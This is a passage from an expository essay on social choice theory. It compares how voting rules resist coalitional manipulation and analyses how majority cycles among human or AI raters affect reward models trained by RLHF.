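| Minimax | Put a last, so that c beats a | 35 | 29 |
| Instant runoff | Nothing works | 0 | – |

Under plurality, the manipulating voters compromise by giving up a favourite who cannot win. Under the other three manipulable rules, b's supporters bury their main rival, a, by ranking it below an alternative they like even less. Burying takes fewer voters under veto and the Borda count than under minimax, because each insincere ballot directly lowers a's score. Under minimax, it has no effect until a loses to c by more than b loses to a, which takes 29 of the 35 voters.

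Instant runoff resists manipulation for a reason that Durand (2025) generalises in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*. He calls an alternative a super Condorcet winner if, in every subset of k alternatives that contains it, it has more than 1/k of first places. Here a qualifies, with 40 percent of first places among all three, 53 percent against b and 75 percent against c. Voters who prefer b to a never rank a first among the remaining alternatives while b is still in the count, so they cannot reduce a's share by misreporting. That share is above average in every round, so a is never eliminated, and it beats b if b reaches the final.

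### How often coalitions could succeed

Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, measured how common such opportunities are. They used 610 surveys from 1977 to 2008 from the Politbarometer, a roughly monthly German poll in which respondents rate politicians on a numerical scale. The median survey had about 1,000 respondents. They treated every set of three politicians in a survey as a separate election, which gave 126,637 elections. For each one, they checked whether the voters who preferred some losing candidate to the winner could together have elected that candidate by changing their votes. The table shows their results converted to coalition rates.

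| Rule | Elections open to a coalition |
|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 2.0% |
| Minimax | 15.4% |
| Plurality | 22.5% |
| Approval voting | 28.1% |
| Borda count | 37.7% |
| Veto | 44.9% |
| Range voting | 81.9% |

Under approval voting, voters approve as many candidates as they like. Under range voting, they rate every candidate and the highest total wins. Range voting does worst because a sincere voter who gives two candidates moderate ratings can always gain influence by exaggerating the difference. If voters first stretch their ratings to the full scale, the figure falls to 29.7 percent, about the same as for approval voting.

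These rates are far above the single-voter rates for electorates of this size. They are upper limits on successful manipulation, because the test assumes that every sympathetic voter joins in, that the coalition knows all the ballots and that nobody on the other side responds. The test also counts a coalition of 400 the same as one of five.

Whom a rule elects matters as well as how well it resists misreporting. Voters can never gain by misreporting under a rule that draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice, but in these surveys that rule elected the candidate with the highest total rating only 52 percent of the time. Instant runoff did so in 94 percent of elections and the Borda count in 95 percent when everyone voted sincerely.

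Green-Armytage and colleagues repeated the exercise with American survey data and four mathematical models. The rules ranked in much the same order as in the German data when tested on the American surveys, a model with voters on an eight-dimensional map, and impartial anonymous culture. Impartial culture was an outlier, under which many rules looked manipulable almost every time. Durand reports that Kim and Roush proved in 1996 that the coalition rate under impartial culture tends to 100 percent for many rules. The model is therefore nearly useless for comparing them, and conclusions about coalitions drawn from it have little bearing on elections with a clear favourite.

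### A favourite strong enough to be safe

Durand's two papers replace impartial culture with the model of the tilted electorate, in which a share θ of voters have one particular ranking and the rest rank at random. Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent introduced it in 1967 to study cycles. For plurality it takes only a few lines to find the tilt at which the favourite becomes safe. In a large electorate with k alternatives, a gets a share θ + (1 − θ)/k of first places. The voters who prefer b to a are a share (1 − θ)/2, and all of them can vote for b. The coalition wins if its share is larger, which means

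θ < (k − 2)/(3k − 2).

Below this threshold the coalition rate tends to 100 percent as voters are added, and above it the rate tends to zero. Durand finds a threshold of this kind for every common rule based on rankings. A lower threshold means that a weaker favourite is already safe:

| Rule | 3 alternatives | 5 alternatives | 10 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0% | 0% | 0% |
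| Minimax | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Plurality | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| Borda count | 25% | 50% | 73% |
| Veto | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With ten alternatives, a coalition can manipulate the Borda count even if 70 percent of voters share a ranking and the others choose theirs at random, because one insincere ballot can change the scores a lot. A voter who moves the leading alternative from second place to last takes eight points away from it, and each additional alternative increases that loss by one point.

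The model has a single favourite and no parties or blocs, so it is somewhat surprising that it works well on real preferences. Durand tested it on 162 American ranked-ballot elections, with between 1,560 and 299,107 voters, and on 2,243 sets of films that Netflix users had rated. He filled in missing preferences and broke ties at random, several times for each set. With five alternatives, the thresholds ranked the rules in nearly the same order as the measured coalition rates, although those rates were much lower for the elections than for the films. Coombs, a rule that repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the most last places, was more vulnerable than predicted. In the film data, the rate for instant runoff stayed below 12 percent with anywhere from three to eleven alternatives.

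*New Simulation Results on Coalitional Manipulation* (2014) reports, however, that instant runoff's advantage seems to disappear when preferences are single-peaked. Suppose that 46 voters have the ranking abc, 14 have bac and 40 have cba, so that nobody puts b last. Instant runoff eliminates b first and then elects a by 60 votes to 40. But b would beat a by 54 to 46, so if 14 of c's supporters rank b first, c is eliminated instead and b wins.

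Alaska's special election of August 2022 had this form. Sarah Palin's supporters who preferred Nick Begich to Mary Peltola could have elected him by ranking him first. The German surveys contain few such cases, but they should be more common where one line of conflict dominates and few voters rank the moderate first.

### What a manipulator needs to know

The coalition rates assume perfect information. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested how much a single manipulator can gain with less. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote on behalf of one member of a committee of 5 to 21 voters choosing among 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received the member's valuation of the candidates and one kind of information about the electorate, then chose a ranking to submit. The score was the average gain over a sincere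 ballot, as a share of the difference in value between the member's best and worst candidates.

In two of the three models of voters, sufficiently large networks that knew only which candidate would win each head-to-head comparison learned to gain by misreporting under all eight rules in the study. Knowing the margins as well added little, except under the Borda count and a related rule that uses it when there is no Condorcet winner.

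The number of first places for each candidate, which an ordinary opinion poll provides, was far less useful. With six candidates, it helped voters manipulate plurality but hardly helped with any other rule. For plurality, the order of the candidates in the poll was about as useful as the numbers, since a voter who wants to compromise mainly needs to know who the two leaders are.

The Borda count was the easiest rule to exploit, and smaller networks were enough to learn how. Minimax and Split Cycle, a newer rule that discards the weakest majority in every cycle, were the most resistant overall. When voters and candidates had positions on a two-dimensional map, no network learned to gain by misreporting under Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's rule, which eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores.

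A manipulator with full information could exploit instant runoff more than some of the other rules, but the networks with partial information gained little. Networks that knew only who would win if everyone voted sincerely still got 30 to 40 percent of the gain available to a fully informed manipulator, whereas the same information was almost useless against minimax and Split Cycle. The coalition studies rank instant runoff first because they measure what many voters can do together in a large electorate. In a committee, where one ballot often matters, minimax seems the safer choice.

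The networks' results also bear on the argument that computational hardness protects elections from manipulation. Manipulating Nanson's rule is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow, but under the other two models of voters the networks learned to manipulate it profitably. This is a limited test of the argument, because there were at most six candidates. For most rules, the networks' share of the best possible gain fell as the number of candidates rose from three to six, so complexity offers some protection when voters have incomplete information.

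All the other committee members voted sincerely in these experiments. In *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, Eggers and Nowacki criticize earlier comparisons of voting systems for assuming this and for ignoring voters' uncertainty about the result. Their method for comparing plurality with instant runoff allows for uncertainty and for strategic voting by others, so a voter has to weigh how likely her ballot is to matter.

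### How many people vote strategically

There is much less evidence on how often voters misreport their preferences than on how often they could gain by doing so. *Tactical voting*, an article on the voting-methods wiki Electowiki, describes a 1988 experiment by Roberta Herzberg and Rick Wilson that was designed to make strategic voting easy. Only 20 to 40 percent of the participants voted strategically, and the rest voted sincerely. One laboratory experiment is a weak basis for predicting an election, but it shows that people with an incentive to misreport don't always do so.

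If 20 to 40 percent of the voters who could help b by misreporting do so in the 100-voter profile, a still wins under plurality, where 2 to 5 voters misreport and b needs 6, and under minimax, where 7 to 14 do and b needs 29. But b wins under the Borda count, where 9 to 19 voters misreport and b needs only 7, and under veto, where at least 7 do and b needs only 2. A rule that a small minority of strategic voters can manipulate is a much greater practical risk than one that fails only if nearly everyone on one side takes part.

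The result can be worse if the other side responds. Suppose that all 35 voters with the ranking bac bury a, the 40 with abc bury b, and c's supporters stay sincere. Under the Borda count, c now wins with 125 points to 93 for a and 82 for b, although 75 of the 100 voters like c least. Holliday and colleagues recall that Borda himself said his method was "intended for only honest men".

Surveys that compare people's votes with their stated favourites would measure directly how often voters misreport, but the rate should be calculated among those who could gain by it. In the 100-voter profile, only the 12 voters with the ranking cba have a reason to misreport under plurality. If 5 of them did so, only 5 percent of the electorate would have voted insincerely, but over 40 percent of those with an incentive would have acted on it.

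Manipulation can also affect an election before anybody votes. Green-Armytage and colleagues note that if voters habitually abandon small parties under plurality, it is very hard for a third party to challenge the two established ones, even if it is better than both. When such parties stop running, voters no longer have a small party to abandon, so they vote sincerely.

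## Cycles in feedback used to train AI: many responses, few raters

Developers of AI systems can face nearly the opposite of a large election, because a language model can write any number of responses to a prompt but only a few people may compare them.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare responses, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives every response a single score. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly. Scores put responses in order, so no reward model can reproduce a majority cycle. In a paper accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, Liu and colleagues prove that such cycles are almost certain when a fixed number of raters rank enough responses. How much this matters for RLHF depends on how many raters rank the responses.

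### When scores can match majorities

Liu and colleagues say that a reward model captures the majority preferences if, whenever a majority prefers response a to response b, a gets the higher score. This condition is weak because the size of the majority doesn't matter. Most reward models used in practice rely on the stricter Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores also determines the share of raters who prefer the higher-scoring response.

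Their first theorem is that, if there are no ties, some reward model captures the majority preferences if and only if there is no majority cycle. A cycle rules out such a model because, if a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, the score of a would have to be higher than itself.

For the other direction, we start at any response, move to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and so on. Because there are finitely many responses, this path either returns to an earlier response, which makes a cycle, or stops at a response that nothing beats. If there are no cycles, the path must stop, and if there are also no ties, the response where it stops beats all the others. We give that response the highest score, set it aside and repeat the process with the rest.

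Checking for cycles of three is enough to detect whether any cycle exists. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. If d also beats b, then b, c and d form a cycle. If b beats d instead, then a, b and d form a cycle. Longer cycles can be shortened in the same way.

A cycle requires at least three responses to the same prompt, but many preference datasets contain only two per prompt. Such data can't show whether the raters would have produced a cycle if they had seen a third response.

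### Splitting the responses into groups

Liu and colleagues' second theorem assumes impartial culture. For three or more raters and k responses, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

1 − c₁ exp(−c₂k),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on the number of raters.

The proof splits the responses into triples that share no responses. As in Sauermann's proof, suppose each rater ranks the responses by assigning each one a random number. Her order within a triple depends only on its three numbers, so the triples are independent. With three raters, each triple forms a cycle with probability 1/18, the 5.6 percent found earlier, so the probability that none of k triples is cyclic is (17/18)^k. Thirty responses contain ten such triples, so the chance of a cycle is at least 43.5 percent. A hundred responses contain 33, so the chance is at least 84.8 percent.

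These figures are conservative, because the proof leaves out cycles among responses from different triples. Groups of four give a better bound. With three raters, four responses have no Condorcet winner with probability 1/9. They can also have a winner while the other three form a cycle. If three responses form a cycle, a fourth can be inserted into the three rankings in 64 ways, and it beats the other three in 17 of them. Any of the four responses can be the winner, so this second case has probability 4 × 1/18 × 17/64, or 5.9 percent. Four responses therefore contain a cycle 17 percent of the time, and a hundred responses, split into 25 separate groups of four, contain one at least 99 percent of the time.

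The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of raters.

| Raters | Responses per group | Chance of a cycle in one group | 30 responses, at least | 100 responses, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5.6% | 43.5% | 84.8% |
| 3 | 4 | 17.0% | 72.9% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.04% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 3 | 6.9% | 51.3% | 90.7% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.4% | 3.8% | 12.0% |
| Very many | 3 | 8.8% | 60.1% | 95.2% |

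The low figures for four and six raters come from ties. Among four raters, a majority needs three votes, so a cycle of three responses would need nine yes answers in total to "a over b?", "b over c?" and "c over a?". Each rater can give at most two, so the total is at most eight. Four responses can still form a cycle if the raters have the rankings abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc, since each response then beats the next by three votes to one. The other two comparisons, a against c and b against d, are tied, so no three of these responses form a cycle. Counting every relabelling of the responses and raters, only one profile in 2,304 has this form.

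The theorem's constants have to cover this case too, so with four raters the proof guarantees a 50 percent chance of a cycle only when there are at least about 6,400 responses. The actual chance must be much higher, since a hundred responses contain 3.9 million sets of four, and on average about 1,700 of these form a cycle.

Under the theorem, a single cycle anywhere is a failure, whatever the number of raters. Yet with three raters, about 94 percent of the 161,700 triples among a hundred responses are consistent on average. Liu and colleagues leave open how far the best reward model must depart from the majorities, but the share of cyclic triples gives a lower bound. In each cyclic triple, the reward model must disagree with the majority on at least one of the three pairs. Since every pair belongs to the same number of triples, the share of pairs on which it disagrees is at least a third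 of the share of cyclic triples. For three raters under impartial culture, this lower bound is 1.9 percent on average. The true minimum may be considerably higher, but it can't be determined from the cycle count alone.

### Responses of unequal quality

Raters don't usually think all responses are equally good, so Liu and colleagues extend their theorem to the Luce model, which gives every response a positive weight. A rater picks her first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then her second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If a has weight 2 and b has weight 1, on average two thirds of raters prefer a to b.

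The bound has the same form as before, provided that all weights lie between two fixed positive numbers, A and B. But the constants now depend on A, B and the number of raters. In the proof, the probability that a triple forms a cycle is at least

(A²/6B²)ⁿ,

where n is the number of raters other than four, which needs a separate argument. If the largest weight is twice the smallest, this is 1/24ⁿ, or one in 13,824 for three raters. To guarantee a 50 percent chance of a cycle, the proof then needs about 29,000 responses for three raters, 17 million for five and 3 quadrillion for eleven.

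For three raters, most of this is slack in the proof. If the weights of three responses are u, v and w, the exact probability of a cycle is

12u²v²w² / ((u + v + w)³(u + v)(v + w)(w + u)).

The chance that the majority preferences of three raters form a cycle among three responses is 1/18 if the responses have equal weights, and 2.5 percent if the weights are 4, 2 and 1. If no weight is more than twice another, the chance is at least 1/24. A hundred such responses then contain a cycle at least 75 percent of the time, a bound that holds even if they are divided into triples without regard to weight.

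It is better to sort the responses by weight first and group neighbours together. When many responses have weights within a fixed range, many of them must be nearly equal in quality, and triples of near-equals form cycles almost as often as under impartial culture. Even if the best of a hundred responses has ten times the weight of the worst, the chance of a cycle with three raters stays above 80 percent. So for small panels, Liu and colleagues' conclusion is much more robust than their constants imply.

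### Which number grows

However, the dependence on the number of raters is partly real. In a Luce population, the share of people who prefer a to b is a's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the log of the weight as the score, so the population has no majority cycle and a reward model can represent its pairwise preferences perfectly. The cycles that Liu and colleagues find come from consulting only a few members of that population.

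If the responses stay fixed and have unequal weights, adding raters drives the chance of a cycle toward zero, because the expected margins grow faster than the random variation, as in the earlier electorate with a five percent tilt. For weights of 4, 2 and 1, the chance is 2.5 percent with three raters and less than one in a million with 101.

With many responses of similar quality, this takes far more raters. Suppose a hundred responses have weights that are each about 0.7 percent larger than the next, so that the best has twice the weight of the worst. The table compares the expected margin between neighbouring responses with its standard deviation.

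| Raters | Expected margin | Standard deviation | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.7 | at least about 85% |
| 1,001 | 3.5 | 32 | at least about 95% |
| 1,000,001 | 3,500 | 1,000 | less than one in a million |

Going from three raters to a thousand makes a cycle more likely, because neighbouring responses are still practically tied. A million raters can tell them apart, with about a 2 percent chance that some pair of neighbours comes out in the wrong order. One such error only swaps two places in the ranking and doesn't create a cycle.

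The probability of a cycle tends to one as responses are added with a fixed number of raters, and to zero as raters are added with a fixed set of unequal responses. Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when both grow. In the example with evenly spaced weights, the expected margin between neighbouring responses is proportional to n/k, so it outgrows the random variation only if n grows faster than k². With a hundred responses, it would take roughly 82,000 raters for the expected margin to match its standard deviation.

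In describing earlier work, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) misstate the theorem in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. They write that the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast "as the annotator pool grows", but the theorem holds the number of raters fixed and lets the number of responses grow. Under impartial culture, the probability of a cycle among three responses never exceeds about 8.8 percent, however many raters are added. Under a Luce model with unequal weights, it approaches zero as raters are added. Dong and colleagues' own theorems do not rely on the misstatement, but a developer who believed it would conclude that hiring more raters makes the problem worse. If the population has a consistent ranking, more raters are the remedy, although the thousand-rater example shows that a moderate increase may not be enough.

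A further question is whose preferences the reward model should match. Liu and colleagues argue that theory should treat the number of raters as finite and the number of responses as potentially infinite, since a language model can always generate another response. But three raters never see most of those responses, so a cycle among them depends on how they would have ranked texts they were never shown. Developers collect feedback to learn what a much larger group of users wants, and for that group n is large.

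The assumption of few raters and many responses is more natural when the raters are the whole group whose opinion counts, like the club members choosing their president. An example would be a hospital's three specialists in a rare disease ranking draft answers to patients' questions.

None of this helps if the population itself has cyclic preferences, because a larger panel makes the cycle more certain. The Luce model excludes such populations by construction, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

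### Winners among many responses

A cycle far down the ranking may do little harm if one response beats all the others, but such a Condorcet winner is unlikely with few raters and many responses. Liu and colleagues extend Sauermann's rate to Luce models, including for even numbers of raters. With four raters and k responses, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as 1/k, faster than the 1/√k for three raters, because a rival needs only two of the four votes to tie a response and prevent it from winning. Liu and colleagues use the result to argue for Nash learning, an alternative to reward models.

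They find it surprising that the probability tends to zero even when one response has a much larger weight than the rest. Suppose one response has ten times the weight of each of its 99 rivals. About 91 percent of people prefer it to any given rival, and with three raters it loses to that rival only 2.3 percent of the time. Across all 99, however, more than two rivals beat it on average. Its chance of being the Condorcet winner is roughly 30 percent, by numerical integration. With 101 raters it wins almost every time. The lack of a Condorcet winner among three raters is therefore weak evidence that the population has no clear favourite.

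The theorem also holds when some raters do not follow the model. In a panel of five, one rater can have any ranking, and in a panel of 101, up to 49 can, even if they coordinate. The probability of a winner still tends to zero as responses are added, as long as the remaining raters choose independently of them and follow a Luce model with bounded weights.

These results concern very large k. Even for three raters and equal weights, the explicit upper bound in Liu and colleagues' theorem drops below 100 percent only at around 10³⁰ responses. Sauermann's formula and Liu and colleagues' simulations give better evidence for realistic numbers. The simulations used a million trials for each combination of three to six raters, 100 to 400 responses and several weights for one favoured response, up to about 1.65 times the weight of the others. The chance that this response won fell at the predicted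 rate.

### Evidence from human raters

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that raters usually rank only a few responses. If three raters rank four responses to each of a thousand prompts, impartial culture predicts a cycle for about 170 of the prompts, compared with about 56 if they rank only three responses. The rates for real raters could be lower, because some responses are clearly better than others, or higher, if raters fall into camps whose rankings together form a cycle.

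None of the studies discussed here counts majority cycles among human raters who judged the same three or more AI responses. Liu and colleagues test their theorems only on simulated rankings, and the real cycle they cite comes from Kurrild-Klitgaard's work on Danish elections.

Dong and colleagues come closest, with experiments on people's ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of types of sushi, and judgements of AI dialogues (MT-Bench).

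They study how a reward model's internal representation affects its ability to fit such data. A reward model converts each response into a list of numbers and computes a score from it, so two responses with the same list get the same score. In their example, two thirds of raters prefer a to b, two thirds b to c and two thirds c to a. If the representation cannot distinguish a from c, the cycle disappears, but the model wrongly gives a and c the same score. With a finer representation that separates them, the cycle remains and no scores can fit it. The number of responses that matters for cycles is therefore the number the reward model can distinguish, which may be smaller than the number it receives.

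Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable error into a part caused by a coarse representation and a part caused by preferences that no set of scores can fit. In all three datasets, the first part fell and the second rose as they made the representation more detailed. This agrees with their theory, but the second part does not measure how often cycles occur. If 60 percent of raters prefer a to b, 60 percent b to c and 60 percent a to c, the majorities rank a above b above c. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two figures imply that 69 percent prefer a to c, so the second part is positive even though there is no cycle.

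### Evidence from AI models

Developers also use AI models as judges in place of human raters. Liu and colleagues assume that every rater has a consistent ranking, but AI judges do not always have one. Yi Xu and others found that AI judges' pairwise preferences can be non-transitive, which makes the ranking of the systems they judge depend on which system serves as the baseline (cited in Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*).

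Chawla and colleagues asked seven language models to compare 50 items in each of four sets. Two sets had correct answers, with American cities compared by population and isotopes by half-life. The other two were jokes and people in dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should kill. Each model judged every pair repeatedly, with four wordings of the question and the items in both orders.

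A model with a single ranking could still contradict itself through random errors. To rule this out, Chawla and colleagues used a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model prefers a to b at least half the time, and b to c at least half the time, it should prefer a to c at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Any model that gives each item a score and adds independent random noise from the same distribution meets this condition.

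The violations were larger than such noise could explain for nearly all combinations of model and task. They remained significant when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

The condition is stricter than the absence of cycles. A model that prefers a to b 60 percent of the time, b to c 70 percent and a to c 65 percent violates the condition but still has a consistent majority ranking. In one set of comparisons, 5.7 percent of the triples of cities violated the condition for the model DeepSeek-R1 14B, but that figure does not measure how many triples formed cycles.

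Chawla and colleagues describe one real cycle. In the Moral Machine dilemmas, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. They don't report how often such cycles occurred.

Their explanation is that a single AI model may contain several consistent rankings and answer from a different one each time, so its repeated answers would resemble the votes in Condorcet's example. They fitted a statistical model of this kind with up to five rankings, and in most cases it predicted comparisons not used in the fitting as well as or better than a single ranking did.

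Majority cycles among AI judges could come from factual errors as well as from disagreements about what is good. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two of its fitted rankings and 41st in the main one. The fitted rankings are also uncertain, because some of the fits did not converge well and Chawla and colleagues have not checked the rankings against other evidence, such as the models' written reasoning.

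### What a split among people implies

Chawla and colleagues also fitted their model to human answers from the Moral Machine. In the largest component, with 59 percent of the comparisons, the answers tended to protect children and pregnant women. In another, with 26 percent, they tended to protect people of high status, such as doctors and executives. The remaining 15 percent had a different pattern.

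These figures are evidence of disagreement but not of cycles. Suppose people formed three blocs of these sizes, each with a fixed ranking. The largest bloc would win every pairwise vote on its own, so the population's majorities would follow its ranking.

A panel of three raters could still produce a cycle, but only if all three come from different blocs, which happens 13.8 percent of the time. Otherwise, at least two raters belong to the same bloc, and that bloc's ranking wins every comparison. In a panel of 101, the largest bloc falls short of a majority about 3 percent of the time.

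The real data are less tidy, because the shares refer to comparisons rather than people and the fitted model allows answers within a component to vary. But the illustration shows that a strongly divided population can have a consistent majority ranking, which a small panel sometimes misses. That consistency has a drawback, since 41 percent of people in the illustration have no influence on the result.

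### A study that would settle the matter

A direct test would compare panels of different sizes, drawn from the same population and ranking the same responses. For example, researchers could take 200 prompts, some with factual answers and others asking for opinions or creative writing, and generate ten responses to each. If 51 people ranked all ten responses to each prompt, the study would need 10,200 rankings and cover 24,000 triples of responses.

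The researchers would then draw many random panels of three, five, eleven and 25 raters from the 51 and record the share of cyclic triples for each panel size, with ties counted separately when a panel has an even number of members. Each explanation of cycles predicts a different pattern:

- If raters rank at random, the share starts at 5.6 percent for three raters and rises towards 8.8 percent.
- If the population has a consistent ranking and the responses differ clearly in quality, the share falls towards zero.
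- If the population itself has cyclic preferences about certain triples, those triples become cyclic more and more often as the panel grows.

Three nearly equal responses would look like the first case even if a much larger panel could rank them. With 51 raters, the margin between two equally preferred responses has a standard deviation of about seven votes, so the study would reliably detect only majorities of roughly 64 percent or more. Repeating the closest comparisons with new raters would help separate persistent cycles from those caused by sampling chance.

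Some of the raters should also judge all 45 pairs of responses one at a time instead of ranking them. This would test Liu and colleagues' assumption that each person's preferences are consistent. The same test on AI judges would distinguish cycles within one judge's repeated answers from cycles caused by disagreement between judges.

Researchers could start with existing data. The joke and sushi datasets that Dong and colleagues used record individual people's ratings or rankings, so anyone could draw small panels from them and count the cycles. The results would cover jokes and sushi rather than AI responses, but they would show how quickly cycles disappear as panels of real people grow.

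## What training does with a cycle, and whether raters can steer the result

A reward model always produces a ranking, so if it is fitted to a majority cycle, it must contradict at least one majority. Which majority it contradicts depends on details such as how often each response appeared in the comparisons. The harm depends on how far the ranking departs from what raters want, how hard developers train the language model to score highly, and how easily a rater can change the result.

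### Why fitted scores follow the Borda count

Developers usually choose the scores under which the raters' answers are most probable according to the Bradley–Terry model. Raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate in every comparison. This improves the fit as long as the predicted rate, averaged over all comparisons, is below the rate at which raters actually chose the response. At the best fit, every response therefore satisfies

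average predicted win rate = average observed win rate.

The observed win rate is the response's Borda count divided by the highest possible count. The predicted win rate rises with the response's score, because all responses are compared against the same set. A response with a higher Borda count therefore gets a higher score.

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Halpern, Micha and colleagues trace the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and credit Siththaranjan and co-authors with restating the result for RLHF. The proof assumes that developers know the raters' preferences on every pair and that the model can give each response any score.

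Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate the consequence with five people who rank three colours. Two have the ranking red, green, blue, and three have blue, red, green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so red has the highest score although three of the five prefer blue to red. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these preferences gives the following predictions:

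| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Blue over red | 60% | 42% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Red wins an average of 70 percent of its comparisons in both columns, blue 60 percent and green 20 percent. To match these averages, the model has to reverse the majority between blue and red.

There is no cycle here, and blue is the Condorcet winner, so reward fitting can override a majority even when the majorities are consistent. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this result as counterintuitive. Defenders of the result can point out that nobody ranks red last, while two of the five rank blue last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda count rewards broad acceptability, and its critics complain that this favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

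Rankings alone cannot settle which colour is better for the group. If blue's supporters like red almost as much, while the other two strongly dislike blue, red gives more satisfaction overall. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) therefore treats formal conditions such as Arrow's as only one of several ways to judge RLHF. Another is distortion, the welfare lost because a rule uses only which option people prefer, not how strongly they prefer it.

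### Which responses were compared

Blue would win if green were not an option, since 60 percent prefer blue to red. Suppose developers draw both responses in each comparison at random from some mixture of the three. Then, with the same rater preferences, red gets the highest score if green makes up more than a fifth of the mixture, and blue does if green makes up less.

With a cycle, the mixture can determine the whole ranking. In Condorcet's example, two thirds of raters prefer a to b, two thirds b to c and two thirds c to a. If the three responses appear equally often, their scores are equal, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect random effects in training to put one slightly ahead. If one response appears twice as often as each of the others, the one that beats it benefits:

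| Response that appears twice as often | Fitted ranking | Majority that the ranking contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| a | c, a, b | b over c |
| b | a, b, c | c over a |
| c | b, c, a | a over b |

Language models make such imbalances likely. Halpern and colleagues note that a model often gives the same answer in many paraphrases, so the number of near-duplicates in the data reflects sampling and filtering as much as anyone's preferences. Ariel Procaccia and co-authors showed that reweighting the comparisons can make the fitted scores robust to near-duplicates.

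The effect on users depends on the next stage of training. In the idealised version that Halpern and colleagues describe, the trained model gives each response a probability proportional to

(its original probability) × exp(s × score),

where s measures how strongly training favours high scores. Red's fitted score is about 0.31 higher than blue's. If the three colours were equally likely before training, s = 1 gives red 51 percent, blue 38 percent and green 11 percent. With s = 10, red gets over 95 percent. Strong optimisation can thus turn a modest error in the scores into a nearly uniform answer.

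### Majorities that the reward model overrides

Real reward models cannot give every response an arbitrary score, because they compute scores from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of features. They prove that fitting the weights with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with any loss from a broad family of convex functions, can violate two conditions. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences form a ranking that some weights can reproduce, the fitted model reproduces it. Pareto optimality requires that a response every rater prefers to another gets the higher score. An earlier result of this kind relied on comparing some pairs more often than others, but theirs holds even if raters compare every pair equally often.

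Their construction is easier to follow with two invented features, length and warmth. Response c has length 0 and warmth 0, b has length 1 and warmth 1, and a has length 2 and warmth 1. A majority of raters like length and warmth equally and rank the responses abc. The others care only about brevity and rank them cba. Because the two rankings are opposites, the best scores are evenly spaced, with b halfway between a and c. Length alone produces this spacing, so warmth gets a weight of zero.

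Now add c′, a near-copy of c that is slightly shorter and a little warmer. The majority prefers c′ to c because the extra warmth outweighs the lost length, and the minority prefers it because it is shorter. But the fitted model rewards only length, so it gives c′ a lower score than c. Ge and colleagues also add a near-copy of each of the other responses to keep the original weights almost unchanged.

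*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that both conditions can still fail with more flexible models, where the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree. The counterexample for degree two uses eight responses. Pareto optimality can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters.

In the examples for weighted sums and polynomials, the model reverses a unanimous preference between two nearly identical responses, so the error itself matters little to raters. The examples are worst cases and do not show how often a large reward model makes such errors.

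Hollender and Kraiczy suggest choosing the comparisons more carefully. For weighted sums, they recover Pareto optimality under suitable assumptions if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the two responses in each comparison always differ by the same amount. Even then, majority consistency can fail.

### One rater per pair

Developers often ask only one rater about each pair of responses. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that this explains why RLHF works well despite the negative results. With one label per pair, each observed win rate is either 0 or 100 percent, so a response's average win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Ranking responses by their number of wins is the Copeland rule, which always puts a Condorcet winner first and reproduces the majority ranking if there is one.

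The "majority" in this result, however, is one person. Suppose a randomly chosen member of the five-person group judges each pair of colours. The rater comparing red and green always chooses red, while the raters for the other two pairs each choose blue with probability 60 percent. Blue then wins both its comparisons 36 percent of the time, and red wins both of its comparisons 40 percent of the time. In the remaining 24 percent, the three labels form a cycle, although the group's majority preferences do not. The fitted model agrees with the labels whenever they are consistent, but it ranks blue, the group's Condorcet winner, first in just over a third of cases.

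Collecting single labels on many similar prompts does not solve this. If the reward model treats the prompts alike, it effectively averages their labels, so blue again beats red 60 percent of the time and red always beats green. The fitted model then ranks by Borda count again, which puts red first.

Xiao and colleagues' other proposal is more robust. Developers would ask several raters about each pair and fit the model to the majority's choice. Blue then has two wins, red one and green none. In a three-way cycle, each response has one win, so the scores are equal. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent AI developers already reduce raters' answers to a majority vote.

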